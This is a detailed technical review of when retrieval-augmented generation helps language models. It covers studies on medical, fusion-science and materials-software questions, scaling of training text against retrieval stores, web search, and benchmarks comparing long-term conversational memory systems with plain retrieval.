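Medicine is a natural place to try retrieval because errors can be harmful and there is plenty of literature to search. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues reported that their MedRAG toolkit raised accuracy on medical questions by up to 18%. But in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) found that retrieval typically changed scores by only a point or two, and that small models often did worse with it. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of medical questions, using four retrievers and four stores: research abstracts from PubMed, medical textbooks, Yahoo Answers, and doctors' replies from the website HealthCareMagic.

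Retrieval had mixed results on questions about inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers compress a fuel capsule until it ignites. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions with expert answers and gave two models the output of research agents that search the literature. Google's Gemma 4, the smaller model, improved by about 14 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improved by about one point, which was not statistically significant.

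The most favourable result comes from materials science. In *MatClaw*, Zhang and Yakobson (2026) built an agent that runs simulations by writing Python code, and tested how well models know the software libraries involved. Retrieving from the libraries' source code raised all five models' scores by 9 to 13 points.

| Test | Model | Closed-book | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams, % correct (Nourbakhsh and colleagues) | Mistral 7B | 75.7 | 68.6–72.3 |
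| | Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4 | 82.3–86.9 |
| Open medical questions, word overlap out of 100 (Nourbakhsh and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1 | 12.8–14.2 |
| Fusion science, marks out of 100 (Radha and colleagues) | Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5–49.4 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9–64.5 |
| Popular software library, % correct (Zhang and Yakobson) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.3 | 87.7 |
| | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 90.0 | 98.7 |
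| Little-used software library, % correct (Zhang and Yakobson) | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 76.3 | 97.3 |

Ranges cover the different stores in the medical study and the two research agents in the fusion study.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the models had already learned in training. Gemini 3.0 Flash gained 8.7 points on pymatgen, a popular library that its training data probably covers well, and 21 points on jobflow-remote, which few people use. PopQA shows the same pattern. In the fusion test, the weaker model, Gemma 4, gained from retrieval, while the stronger one, GPT-5.4, gained little. Prior knowledge alone can't explain GPT-5.4's result, because it was still missing more than a third of the marks. Half of the test consisted of numerical calculations and symbolic derivations. GPT-5.4 scored 55.3 on the calculations, its lowest mark for any type of question, and a model that retrieves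 a paper on laser fusion still has to do the calculation itself. Gemma 4 made fewer serious physics errors with retrieval, which suggests that it had been missing facts that the literature could supply.

Stronger models can also benefit more from retrieval. On the pymatgen questions, retrieval removed 48% of the errors of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the oldest model in the test, and 87% of the errors of Gemini 3.0 Flash. Both models searched the same store, but the newer one was more accurate without retrieval and also made better use of what it found. The remaining errors matter a lot for an agent that writes code in many steps. An agent that couldn't correct its mistakes would complete 50 steps without an error in about 1 of 200 attempts if it got each step right 90% of the time, and in about half of its attempts if it got each step right 98.7% of the time.

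The MatClaw test was also unusually easy for retrieval. A language model wrote multiple-choice questions from the libraries' files, and the system being tested then searched those same files. Every question therefore had an answer in the store, probably in similar words. On another 500 questions, written from a simulation program's documentation, 99.6% of answers were correct with BM25, slightly more than with vector search. The test is a reasonable model of a programmer looking up a function in a manual, but few medical questions are like that.

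The medical study supports this explanation. The only set of open questions with a large gain was BioASQ, whose questions experts wrote from PubMed literature. With PubMed as the store, Llama 3.1 8B's score on BioASQ rose from 21.7 to 27.4, and the 70B version's rose from 21.9 to 29.0. With Yahoo Answers as the store, the 8B model's score fell to 20.1. On most of the other sets, the change was less than a point. Several of these sets contain questions that people asked doctors online, and the reference answer is one doctor's reply, which a research abstract is unlikely to contain.

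### How far to trust the medical result

Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters far more than retrieval, and that the main bottleneck is that models use evidence poorly. There is good reason to doubt the first conclusion for open questions, because the study scored those answers mainly with ROUGE-L. This metric measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference answer, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent. If the reference is "Stop taking it and call your doctor", then "You should discontinue the drug and seek medical advice" would score close to zero, because the two share only the word "and" even though they give the same advice.

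A measure this crude can't separate good systems from bad ones very well. Without retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 13.06 and the 70B version averaged 14.22, a difference of only 1.16 points even though the larger model has almost nine times as many parameters. Retrieval from PubMed raised the smaller model's average by 1.18 points, about as much as moving to the larger model, and on this scale both gains look trivial. The researchers also used BERTScore, which compares texts through embeddings, and again found gaps of only one or two points between the best retrieval setup and no retrieval. It is unclear how many points a better medical answer would add on that scale.

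Accuracy on the exams is a better measure, and the losses of small models are harder to dismiss on it. Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B all did worse with each of the four stores than without retrieval. But exam questions are a poor test of what retrieval can add. Llama 3.1 8B already got 83% right without it, and the models may well have seen some of the questions in training, since the question sets have been public for years.

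Some of the losses may also have little to do with medicine. When the researchers put worked examples in the prompt, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82.9% with one example to 10.1% with ten. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model had presumably stopped giving answers in a form that the grader could read. Retrieved passages also make prompts longer, so they may cause the same problem. Llama 3.1 70B scored 89.1% on questions from the US medical licensing exam without retrieval, 81.1% with textbooks and 91.7% with Yahoo Answers. Yahoo Answers is probably not a better medical reference than textbooks, so something else may explain the ten-point gap.

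The best evidence for a reading problem comes from a smaller experiment in the same study. The researchers had a language model pick 100 yes/no/maybe research questions for which it judged that every retriever had returned enough information. With the passages that BM25 found, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 41% closed-book to 66%, while Qwen2.5 72B's went from 38% to 35%. With 100 questions, each figure could easily be off by ten points, but the gap between the two models is too large to be sampling error. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, Llama's score fell from 66% to 26%, well below its closed-book score. So a sufficient passage does not guarantee a better answer, at least from these models. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the MatClaw results suggest that newer models read retrieved text more reliably.

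The contrast with MedRAG is also smaller than it first appears. Its headline gain of "up to 18%" is the best result among 41 combinations of store, retriever and model, and a typical gain is one or two points. Xiong and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions and tested models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. Models of that generation had probably memorised less medicine, so retrieval could help them more.

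### Dividing text between training and the store

All of these tests use finished models, and outsiders rarely know exactly what text such a model was trained on. For *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained their own models, with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens from a large collection of web text. They built searchable stores from text they had held back from training. They varied the amount of training text and the size of the store separately. Each smaller store was a subset of the larger ones, so the stores differed only in size. For each question, the models received the five passages that matched it best.

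The main measure was perplexity, which reflects how surprised a model is by the correct answer. If the answer has T tokens and the model gives the i-th token a probability p_i, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p_i\Big)$$

A model that is certain of every correct token has a perplexity of 1, and higher numbers are worse. Singh and colleagues preferred this to accuracy because it changes smoothly, while accuracy stays flat until the correct answer overtakes a wrong one. They then fitted a formula for perplexity, L:

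$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} - \frac{C}{N^{\delta}\,(D/N)^{\zeta}}\,\ln(1+\eta R)$$

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and R the number of tokens in the store. The other letters are constants, fitted separately for each benchmark. Larger models and more training text lower perplexity towards a floor of L₀, with diminishing returns. The last term, the contribution of retrieval, grows with the logarithm of the store's size, so doubling a large store adds about as much as the previous doubling did. On seven of nine benchmarks, both δ and ζ were positive, so retrieval lowered perplexity less for larger models and for models with more training per parameter. On results left out of the fitting, the formula had an average error of 6.3%, compared with 9.2% for a version without the retrieval term.

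In the median case, a small store with only one token per parameter gave 91% of the largest gain the researchers observed. By that measure, a model with a billion parameters would get most of the benefit from a store of about a billion tokens, and most of a large collection is better used for training. Adding text to the training set helped more than adding it to the store until the model had about five training tokens per parameter. Above that, each token in the store replaced several training tokens. However, creating the embeddings for the largest store took about half as much computation as training the 1-billion-parameter model.

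Singh and colleagues filled the store with text that was already in the models' training data. For models with 728 million parameters or more, retrieving this text gave 72% to 92% of the gain from retrieving new text. So retrieval mostly helped these models recover information they had been trained on but had not retained. New information made a large difference only for models with little training.

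The choice of measure also reversed one of the conclusions. Smaller and less-trained models gained the most when measured by perplexity, but larger and better-trained models gained the most when measured by accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For example, a retrieved passage might raise a small model's probability for the right answer from 0.1% to 1%, and for a wrong option from 2% to 5%. The right answer becomes ten times more likely, which improves perplexity, but the model still picks the wrong one. A larger model's probability for the right answer might rise from 30% to 45% while a wrong option stays at 40%. This is a much smaller proportional change, but it makes the model's answer correct. Accuracy is the relevant measure for anyone who cares about correct answers, and its pattern agrees with the MatClaw test, where newer models removed more of their errors.

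Retrieval helped the models with factual questions but hardly at all with GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. The researchers read the retrieved passages to find out why. Factual questions often need only one date or number, which a passage can supply even if most of it is irrelevant. Asked when someone was last on the moon, a model answered "200 years ago" without retrieval and 1972 after it received passages about the Apollo programme. An arithmetic problem already states its numbers, and the model has to work out how to combine them. For those problems the search returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings, which only occasionally contained something useful, such as the number of pints in a gallon.

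Singh and colleagues tried to improve the search by adding the correct answer to the query, which no real user could do. Results improved on factual and common-sense questions but barely changed on arithmetic. Their models were small, and models of that size tend to be poor at arithmetic, so the result doesn't rule out that a stronger model could learn something from a well-chosen worked example. It is consistent with the fusion study, where literature searches did little for a model that was getting calculations wrong.

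### Current models with web search

In experiments with live web search, accuracy also depends on the search tool. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.4 on the same questions with three tools. It answered 48.6% correctly without search, 70.1% with OpenAI's own web search, 41.0% with Tavily (a search service for AI systems) and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. This mix of gains and losses is what the break-even formula predicts for a model with a fairly high closed-book score. Qwen3.8-27B improved with all three tools, but its best score was only 42.4%, lower than GPT-5.4's score without search.

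Retrieval improves accuracy most on facts that have changed since a model's training ended. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models checked claims about topics such as company revenue and sports, where a once-correct answer may be out of date. Search raised accuracy by 27 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and by 42 for gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model. Without search, all the models scored about the same, so size helped mainly in using the search results. The accuracy figures exclude questions that a model declined to answer, so a model could score higher in one condition by declining more often there, without getting more questions right.

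How much a model reads also matters. When the open-weight models in the study answered sports questions from the snippets on a search results page, 20% of their answers were out of date. When they cited a page they had opened, 1 of 48 answers was out of date. The second sample is small, and models may open pages more often for some questions than for others, but the difference is large.

Search can also change a model's behaviour without finding anything useful, since being told to do research may make the model plan more carefully. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 26 engineering tasks, is designed to separate this effect from the benefit of the information found. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and two other models attempt every task eight times with web search and eight times without, on the same budget. The search covers a fixed copy of the web from October 1, 2026, so later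 changes to pages can't affect the comparison. In a follow-up on five tasks, Opus and Sol are told to research earlier work before they write any code. In control runs, they get the same instruction but have no web access and are asked to rely on what they know and the files they have. Any advantage over these controls should come from the web rather than extra planning.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that turning search on lowered overall accuracy on two safety tests, BBQ and SafetyBench. BBQ gives a model a short story about people from different social groups and asks a question about them. Often the story doesn't contain enough information to answer, and the correct response is that the answer is unknown. With search on, accuracy on BBQ was 77.8% through the API and 75.9% in the chat product. Web pages can't provide evidence about the invented people in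 these stories, but they might lead a model to guess.

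## Benchmarks of memory across long conversations and tasks

Many of the tests that compared models with and without retrieval used public facts, some of which the models already knew. Benchmarks of long-term memory use questions about an invented user's past, which a model can seldom answer without the history. Researchers can also use these benchmarks to compare plain retrieval with pasting the full history into the prompt or having a model turn the history into notes beforehand.

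### How a memory benchmark works

LongMemEval, a widely used benchmark from 2025, has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. In the standard version, a history has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens, and only a few sessions are relevant to the question. The system under test processes the sessions in order and receives the question at the end. A judge model then compares the system's answer with a reference answer.

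| Type of question | What the system has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Find one statement in one session | How big a discount the user will get at FreshMart |
| Several sessions | Combine statements made at different times | The average age of the user, the user's parents and grandparents |
| Changed fact | Use the latest version | Whether the user can eat prawns, after an allergist has cleared them |
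| Time | Work out a date, a duration or an order | Whether the user fixed the fence before trimming the goats' hooves |
| Abstention | Recognise that the history has no answer | The name of a dog that the user never mentioned |

The prawn and dog examples are invented, and the others come from the benchmark. Some questions ask for advice instead of a fact, and for those the judge checks whether the answer uses something the user said about their preferences.

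A judge model can accept a correct answer that is worded differently, which the word-overlap scores in the medical study could not do. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, and it agreed with human graders on 95.1% of LongMemEval answers. This agreement rate is high enough to establish a ten-point gap between two systems, but too low to establish a one-point gap.

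Faulty questions are a bigger problem than faulty judging. *MEMTRACE* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined 230 apparent failures on three benchmarks, LongMemEval, LoCoMo and RealMem. In 67 of them (29%), the reference answer was wrong or the history didn't support it, so the system was not at fault. The judge was wrong in only three. A perfect memory system would therefore score below 100% on these tests, and the last few points between a good system's score and the maximum may not mean much.

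### Plain retrieval against constructed memory

Many companies and researchers have built systems that construct a memory of organised notes, on the theory that these are easier to use than a raw transcript. He et al. compared eleven of these systems with plain RAG. Some extract short facts into a flat list, some sort memories into tiers, and some link them in a graph. Two use models trained by reinforcement learning to decide what to write.

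The plain RAG system did much less. It split the raw conversation into chunks of about 1,024 characters, usually without breaking up a turn, and added a date to each chunk. It then ran a keyword search and a vector search and reranked the combined results. In a two-round version, the answering model checked whether the retrieved chunks were enough and, if not, wrote another query.

The researchers ran every system on LongMemEval, PersonaMem-v2 and MINT-Eval. In PersonaMem-v2, a model chooses the reply that best suits a user's unstated preferences. In MINT-Eval, it answers questions about long series of changes, such as edits to a wiki page or a program's code. The answering models were Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.6-27B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on a low reasoning setting. These are Luna's results on LongMemEval.

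| What GPT-5.6 Luna received | % correct |
|---|---|
| No history | 17.6 |
| Full history | 84.0 |
| Plain RAG, one round | 82.0 |
| Plain RAG, two rounds | 90.0 |
| Only the gold evidence | 92.8 |
| Constructed memory (eleven systems) | 63.0–84.0 |

To save money, He and colleagues tested Luna on a sample of 100 questions. Scores from 100 questions would be whole percentages, so the rows with 17.6% and 92.8% probably use all 500. Differences of three or four points in this table could easily be due to chance. The results were similar for the Qwen models, which answered all 500 questions. With Qwen3.6-27B, two rounds of plain retrieval scored 81.4%, and the constructed memories scored between 58.8% and 79.4%.

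Eleven systems, each tested on three benchmarks with three models, give 99 comparisons. Constructed memory beat two-round retrieval in 9 of them, none on LongMemEval, and beat one-round retrieval in 22. Part of plain RAG's advantage therefore comes from letting the model search again, which designers could also add to many of the other systems. Still, a system that takes hours to build its notes should beat a single search of the transcript in more than 22 of 99 comparisons.

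Most earlier papers had not made this comparison. He and colleagues reviewed the papers behind the systems they tested and five other influential papers. Excluding HippoRAG2, which began as a RAG system, they found only three that reported results for plain RAG. The others mainly compared one constructed memory with another.

### Whether the comparison was fair

A system that can read more text has an advantage, so the researchers tried to match retrieval budgets by adjusting k until each system read roughly the same share of its store as one-round RAG, or more. For most systems this meant raising k above the developers' default, which usually improved the score.

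The share of a memory store that a model reads is a poor measure of its reading budget when the system compresses heavily. LightMem reduced each LongMemEval history to about 9,700 tokens. Luna read about 3.5% of that, or about 340 tokens per question, compared with about 2,300 for one-round RAG. LightMem's entire store was small enough to fit in the prompt, so its score of 77% may partly reflect too small a budget.

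This objection doesn't apply to the systems with large stores. MAGMA, PlugMem and MemoryOS each gave Luna between 4,300 and 6,400 tokens per question, more than the roughly 3,400 from two-round RAG. They scored 76%, 70% and 80%, while two-round RAG scored 90%.

Constructed memory also used many more tokens. To answer 100 LongMemEval questions, two-round RAG used 0.65 million tokens, while the other systems used between 5 million and 237 million, mostly to write and maintain their notes. This difference is overstated on LongMemEval because it has only one question per history. PersonaMem-v2 has about 25, which spreads the tokens used to write the notes over more questions, but with Qwen3.6-27B the constructed memories still used between 4 and 34 times as many tokens as two-round RAG.

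Whether one round of retrieval beats the full history depends on the model. Luna did about as well with either. Qwen3.6-27B scored 68.4% with the full history and 77.6% with one round, and Qwen3.5-4B scored 58.6% and 70.2%. The full history contains everything a search could return, so the smaller models must have had trouble picking out the relevant sentences from 115,000 tokens. For a stronger model, the main benefit of one-round retrieval here is that the model reads about a fiftieth of the text.

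### How notes lose what the transcript had

He et al. use the term "memory tax" for questions that plain RAG answers correctly and a constructed memory gets wrong, and "memory benefit" for the reverse. For example, with Qwen3.6-27B on LongMemEval, one-round RAG scored 77.6% and SimpleMem scored 73.6%. SimpleMem got 12% of all questions wrong that RAG had got right, and 8% right that RAG had got wrong. The researchers traced the losses to three causes.

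One cause is that the notes leave information out. A user wrote that 500 points at FreshMart would get them $5 off their next purchase. Memory-R2 recorded that the user shopped there more often because of a "500 points discount offer", and later answered that the discount was $1. In another case, SimpleMem wrongly recorded the day a user's laptop backpack arrived, January 20, as the day the user started using it. Human annotators compared 500 turns of conversation with the notes each system made from them. MemoryOS's notes kept all the information from 98.4% of the turns, PlugMem's from 79.6% and Memory-R2's from 72.6%.

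A memory system can also keep information but make it harder to find. It may split one statement into several notes, so that the search finds one and misses another. It may also include the statement in a long user profile, where it is harder to pick out, or reword it so that it no longer resembles the question. To separate this problem from missing information, He and colleagues gave the answering model only the notes that contained the evidence. With these notes, MAGMA and LightMem scored far better than with their own searches, and nearly as well as when the model was given the original turns. Their notes were mostly adequate, but their searches often didn't return the right ones.

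The third cause is dependence on the model. Plain RAG builds its index without a language model, so only the answering model affects the result. A constructed memory also depends on the model that wrote the notes, and scores changed noticeably when the researchers used a different one. Switching to a weaker answering model also lowered accuracy more for many of these systems than for plain RAG. This matters for a product that keeps a user's memories for years, because the company will probably replace the model several times.

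### Where notes or the full history did better

The alternatives had their best results on MINT-Eval. Luna scored 39.7% with the full history, 38.4% with Mem-T and 37.8% with PlugMem, compared with 34.5% with two-round retrieval. One question was how many days a file had existed in a software project. Plain RAG missed the entry that created the file and answered 28 days. SimpleMem had turned each code change into a dated sentence, and the model used the two relevant sentences to work out the correct answer, two days. Searching for the few closest chunks is poorly suited to questions like this, where the answer depends on following one item through a long series of similar changes.

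The full history did not help every model on MINT-Eval. Qwen3.6-27B scored 28.7% with it and 33.1% with two rounds of retrieval. If a history did not fit in a model's context window, the researchers cut off the oldest part.

Notes can also help with ordinary conversations. In one LongMemEval question, the model has to count the properties a user viewed before making an offer on a townhouse. Plain RAG filled its prompt budget with long chunks, and the model answered "one". Memory-R2 had a short note for each viewing, so all the notes fitted in the prompt and the model correctly answered "four". Converting "three weeks ago" into a date when the note was written also helped with the question about the fence and the goats.

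The same technique can succeed on one question and fail on another. When a user asked the assistant to forget their interest in science documentaries, MAGMA recorded that the user did not want recommendations for them, and the model correctly suggested the comedy *Ted Lasso* for a long flight. Another user asked the assistant to forget that they collected antique maps. MAGMA's note of the request restated the hobby, and the model recommended antique maps to suit the user's collection.

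Searching the notes and the transcript together seems to keep most of the benefit and reduce the losses. He and colleagues added the raw history to three systems' searches and reranked all the results together. With Qwen3.6-27B, SimpleMem's score on LongMemEval rose from 73.6% to 82.8%, slightly above two-round RAG. MemoryOS rose from 48.2% to 53.0% on PersonaMem-v2, where two-round RAG scored 48.7% and the best unmodified system 50.2%. These gains suggest that notes are more useful alongside the transcript than in place of it. Keeping the transcript increases the privacy risk, since it holds everything the user said, including things that good notes would leave out.

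### Do the benchmarks favour plain lookup?

Plain retrieval may look good because the questions are easy for it. To test this, He and colleagues built a crude search that picks the two rarest words in a question and looks for chunks that contain them. With Qwen3.6-27B answering, this method scored above 50% on 6 of 15 memory benchmarks, including 58.8% on LoCoMo. It scored 46.2% on LongMemEval and 20.4% on MINT-Eval. Many questions in these benchmarks repeat the wording of the evidence, which leaves little room for a more elaborate memory system to improve results.

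LongMemEval leaves almost no room to improve on plain retrieval. Luna scored 90.0% with two-round retrieval and 92.8% when given the gold evidence, so even a perfect memory could have gained only about three points. An imperfect memory could still score far below plain retrieval.

PersonaMem-v2 is a better test of the objection because it leaves plenty of room for improvement over plain retrieval. Luna scored 69.7% with the gold evidence and 48.4% with two rounds of plain retrieval, but none of the eleven constructed memories gained any of the up to 21 points available. The questions are about implicit preferences, which notes are supposed to capture well. Luna's results are complicated by its tendency to choose generic replies over personalised ones, apparently to avoid relying on stereotypes or sensitive information, and it scored lower than Qwen3.6-27B with most systems. But even with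 Qwen3.6-27B, the best constructed memory gained only 1.5 of a possible 24 points. The benchmarks' bias towards lookup therefore does not explain why current systems gain little where lookup is weak.

Accuracy also depends on the length of the history. LongMemEval has a longer version with histories averaging about a million tokens. With Qwen3.6-27B, one round of plain retrieval scored 64.4% on it, compared with 77.6% on the standard version. Longer histories contain more passages that resemble the right one, as the theory of interference predicts. Someone who uses an assistant every day for a few years could well exceed a million tokens, so the standard version probably overstates how well plain retrieval would work for them.

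### Remembering how to do a job

Agents that carry out tasks need to remember different things than chat assistants do, such as which menu contains a setting or why an earlier attempt failed. He and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-4B. For each new task, plain RAG found the two most similar past tasks and put their full records in the prompt. This raised success on household tasks in a text-based simulation from 52.2% to 73.1%, and on customer service tasks from 61% to 69%, but lowered the score on a simulated shopping site from 45.9 to 38.4.

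Systems that distilled past tasks into advice had equally mixed results. On customer service, G-Memory reached 78%, while ReasoningBank scored 51%, ten points below an agent with no memory. All four systems tested did worse on the shopping site than an agent with no memory. A record of buying one product may be a poor guide to buying another, and a small model may follow it too closely.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of memory directly. Its histories are records of agents using websites, including an online shop, a forum and the workplace software ServiceNow. Each record, called a trajectory, covers one task and contains the pages the agent saw and the actions it took. The larger version gives the memory system about 500 trajectories per question, or about 115 million tokens, roughly a thousand times the length of a standard LongMemEval history.

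The 451 questions cover what an experienced colleague would know. Some ask what a page contains, how the site changes after an action, or which steps complete a common task. Others describe a problem an inexperienced worker has run into and ask what is wrong. Some questions also have a false premise that the model must notice. Many questions can only be answered from trajectories in which the agent failed, so a system that saves only its successes would miss them.

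Wu and colleagues ran two preliminary tests that help separate retrieval misses from reading errors. Without any history, the best model answered 14.1% of the questions correctly, so the answers have to come from memory. In the second test, the researchers supplied the trajectories that contained the answer, which removes retrieval failure as a source of error.

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.4 mini |
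|---|---|---|
| No history | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| The right trajectories in full | 59.6% | 65.3% |
| The relevant parts, with notes | 82.5% | 86.3% |

Even with the right trajectories, Qwen3.5-9B missed about 40% of the questions. More than half of those errors disappeared when the researchers cut the trajectories down to the relevant parts and added notes on procedures. Some of the errors occurred because full trajectories were too long for the context window. A system that retrieves whole documents can therefore have perfect recall and still give the model too much text.

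GPT-5.4 mini did better still, at 89.7%, when it worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and could open and search the trajectories as files. But no setup scored much above 50% on the questions about a worker's problem. Those questions require the model to recognise an earlier failure in a new situation, which it can fail to do even with the right record.

When systems had to find the evidence themselves, a simple RAG method scored 40.1% and the strongest RAG baseline scored 48.5%. The researchers' own RAG system, which keeps separate collections of page contents, events and advice, scored 57.8%. Codex scored 69.3% by searching the stored files, and a version with added instructions and helper programs scored 72.5%. Codex scored 89.7% when given the right files, 17.2 points higher, which suggests that finding the evidence still causes more errors than reading it. The comparison is rough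 because the preliminary tests left out the false-premise questions and used a different procedure.

Codex took about three minutes per question when searching this way, nearly seven times as long as the researchers' RAG system. That delay is acceptable for an agent about to spend an hour on a task, but not for a chat assistant.

### Tracing an error to its source

A wrong answer may come from a mistake the system made months earlier. Deng and colleagues built a tool that records every operation in a memory system and shows which earlier pieces of information went into each later one. Human annotators used these records to find the earliest operation whose correction would have fixed the answer. They sorted the errors into five kinds: the system never wrote the information down, damaged it in an update, deleted it, failed to retrieve it, or retrieved it and still answered wrongly.

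They collected 40 errors from each of four systems, all with GPT-4.1 mini as the answering model. Plain RAG has no step that extracts facts, so it can't make extraction errors, and many of its errors were retrieval failures. Mem0, a popular constructed memory, made more varied mistakes. It tended to keep the general point and lose the details. For example, it recorded that a user had a new tennis racket from a sports store downtown, then later changed the note to the user working on their tennis with a new racket. After that, the system couldn't answer where the racket came from. It also merged two visits to car shows into one.

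EverMemOS, another constructed memory, rarely failed to store information but often failed to retrieve it, sometimes because its reranker moved the right memory out of the top ten. All four systems, including one that kept the conversation in the context window, sometimes answered wrongly even when the right evidence was in the prompt. No deletion errors appeared, probably because only Mem0 deletes memories, and it rarely does.

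In *MEMGUARD*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) quantified failures on LoCoMo in a similar analysis, assigning each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. When the conversation contained the answer, 63.8% of errors arose in retrieval. When it did not and the system should have abstained, 97.7% arose in writing to memory, because an unsupported or overgeneralised statement had entered the store. For example, a user might mention that a friend may move to Lisbon, and the system might record that the user is interested in moving there. If the user later asks what date they are moving, the note makes the question look answerable.

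The 97.7% figure depends partly on the rule of attributing each error to the earliest stage that went wrong. An error that follows a vague note counts as a writing error, even though a careful model might still have declined to answer after reading the note. The figure also doesn't apply to plain RAG, which stores what people said without rewriting it. Plain RAG can still retrieve the remark about the friend and misread it, but the model or a person can check the original words.

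Automatic diagnosis is not yet reliable. With GPT-5.4, Deng and colleagues' main diagnostic tool identified the right kind of error in 54% of cases and the exact faulty operation in 38%. Using its diagnoses to rewrite Mem0's prompts still raised accuracy on LoCoMo from 59.1% to 66.7%. Rewriting the prompts without a diagnosis lowered accuracy to 44.7%.

### Outdated and misapplied memories

A personal memory may be accurate and closely related to the question but still be the wrong one to use, whereas an encyclopedia article on the moon landing is equally relevant to any reader.

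A memory that matches the question can still be the wrong one to use, most often because the facts have changed. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who needs a departure date for an out-of-office reply. One message says that the user leaves for Lisbon on March 7, and a later one says that the original flight on March 14 is going ahead. Both match the question, but only the later one should affect the answer. Deleting the earlier message would prevent this error, but some questions require outdated information. For example, the system needs all the old schedules when a user asks how the timing of their diabetes medication has changed. Whether a memory is out of date therefore depends on the question, so the system can't settle it when it stores the memory.

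In a shared store, the newest message may also have less authority than an older one. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a research team whose members ask an assistant how to make a compound. The closest match is one chemist's log of an earlier experiment, but the team has since banned the compound because it is toxic. If another chemist writes up old results after the ban, sorting by date would rank that write-up above the ban. The researchers' system gives team decisions priority over individual notes. They also propose measuring how often outdated memories appear in the first five results, because ordinary recall doesn't penalise a system for retrieving the old log along with the ban.

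A model can also apply a true memory to the wrong situation. Ha and colleagues imagine a store with three entries: that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, that the user's friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better, and that the assistant should suggest common painkillers for headaches. If a user with a headache asks whether to take ibuprofen, the second and third entries match the question most closely. A model that sees only those two may recommend a drug that is dangerous for a user with asthma. Ha and colleagues propose storing facts, events and rules of behaviour separately, and searching each according to what the question requires. By their count, 55.6% of the errors on answerable questions involved one type of memory crowding out another.

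Sometimes the retrieved memory is about the right person and subject but comes from a different occasion. Yang, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *RaMem*, call this context collapse. If someone asks what Sarah decided after her appointment in late March, a note about her decision after a June appointment closely matches the question but gives the wrong answer. Short notes make this more likely because they often leave out when and where a conversation took place. The RaMem system stores the dates and participants with each memory, identifies the period the question refers to, and puts memories from that period first.

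The system scored higher than SimpleMem on LoCoMo, but the gains were uneven. Scores measure word overlap with the reference answer, out of 100. With GPT-4.1 mini, the score rose from 51.1 to 58.1 on questions about a single fact and from 58.6 to 61.6 on questions about time, but only from 43.5 to 43.7 on questions that combine several facts. With the older GPT-4o, questions that combine several facts showed the largest gain, from 35.9 to 47.3. Dates clearly help, but the gain is hard to rely on because it varies so much between the two models.

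Wang and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, which uses a trusted label, such as an account name, to search only the relevant person's memories. They compared this with searching everyone's memories together, using 3,767 questions from two benchmarks, RHELM and MemOps, whose histories belong to 87 users or groups of users.

Restricting the search raised the share of needed evidence in the top 20 results from 43.2% to 53.3% and cut the number of similarity calculations by 98.3%. The improvement in recall is partly guaranteed, because removing other people's records can only move the right ones up the list. Better answers were not guaranteed, but three models' accuracy was 5.3 to 6.8 points higher with the restricted search on a sample of 1,523 questions. Most assistants presumably keep each user's memories separate already, so the result matters most for shared assistants and for people who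 use one account for several projects or clients.

Even the restricted search missed nearly half of the needed evidence, and it does not exclude a person's own outdated memories. The researchers also had models judge from the text alone whether a memory suited the question. In a small test of 72 cases, neither of the two methods caught any unsuitable memories when limited to rejecting at most 1% of the needed ones. Using labels that the system recorded at the time, such as whose memory it was and whether the user had since asked to forget it, did keep the needed evidence. A plain transcript with names and dates contains some of those labels, but a summary may have lost them.

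## Experiments that add irrelevant passages

A search that finds the right passage usually also returns several irrelevant ones. If a user asks "Can I eat the paella?", the top ten results may include the March message about prawns, a rice recipe and a plan for somebody else's birthday dinner. To measure the effect of the extra text, researchers hold the question and the gold passage (the one that contains the answer) fixed and change the rest of the prompt.

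Researchers can vary the number and kind of distractors, which are passages that don't contain the answer. For the paella question, a message about a broken printer is a random distractor, while the birthday plan is a hard distractor because it is on the same subject. Researchers can also keep the same passages and move the gold passage to the beginning, middle or end.

The gold passage is always in the prompt, which simulates a successful search, so any loss of accuracy comes from how the model reads. These experiments therefore measure how far distractors lower a₁ in the break-even formula. Leaving out the gold passage and comparing the result with closed-book accuracy measures the damage from a failed search instead. Adding passages also makes the prompt longer, so the more careful experiments compare different kinds of distractor at the same prompt length.

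### Three early findings

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to grade-school arithmetic word problems. A problem about one person's savings, for example, might also mention a neighbour's rent. Accuracy fell sharply. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer.

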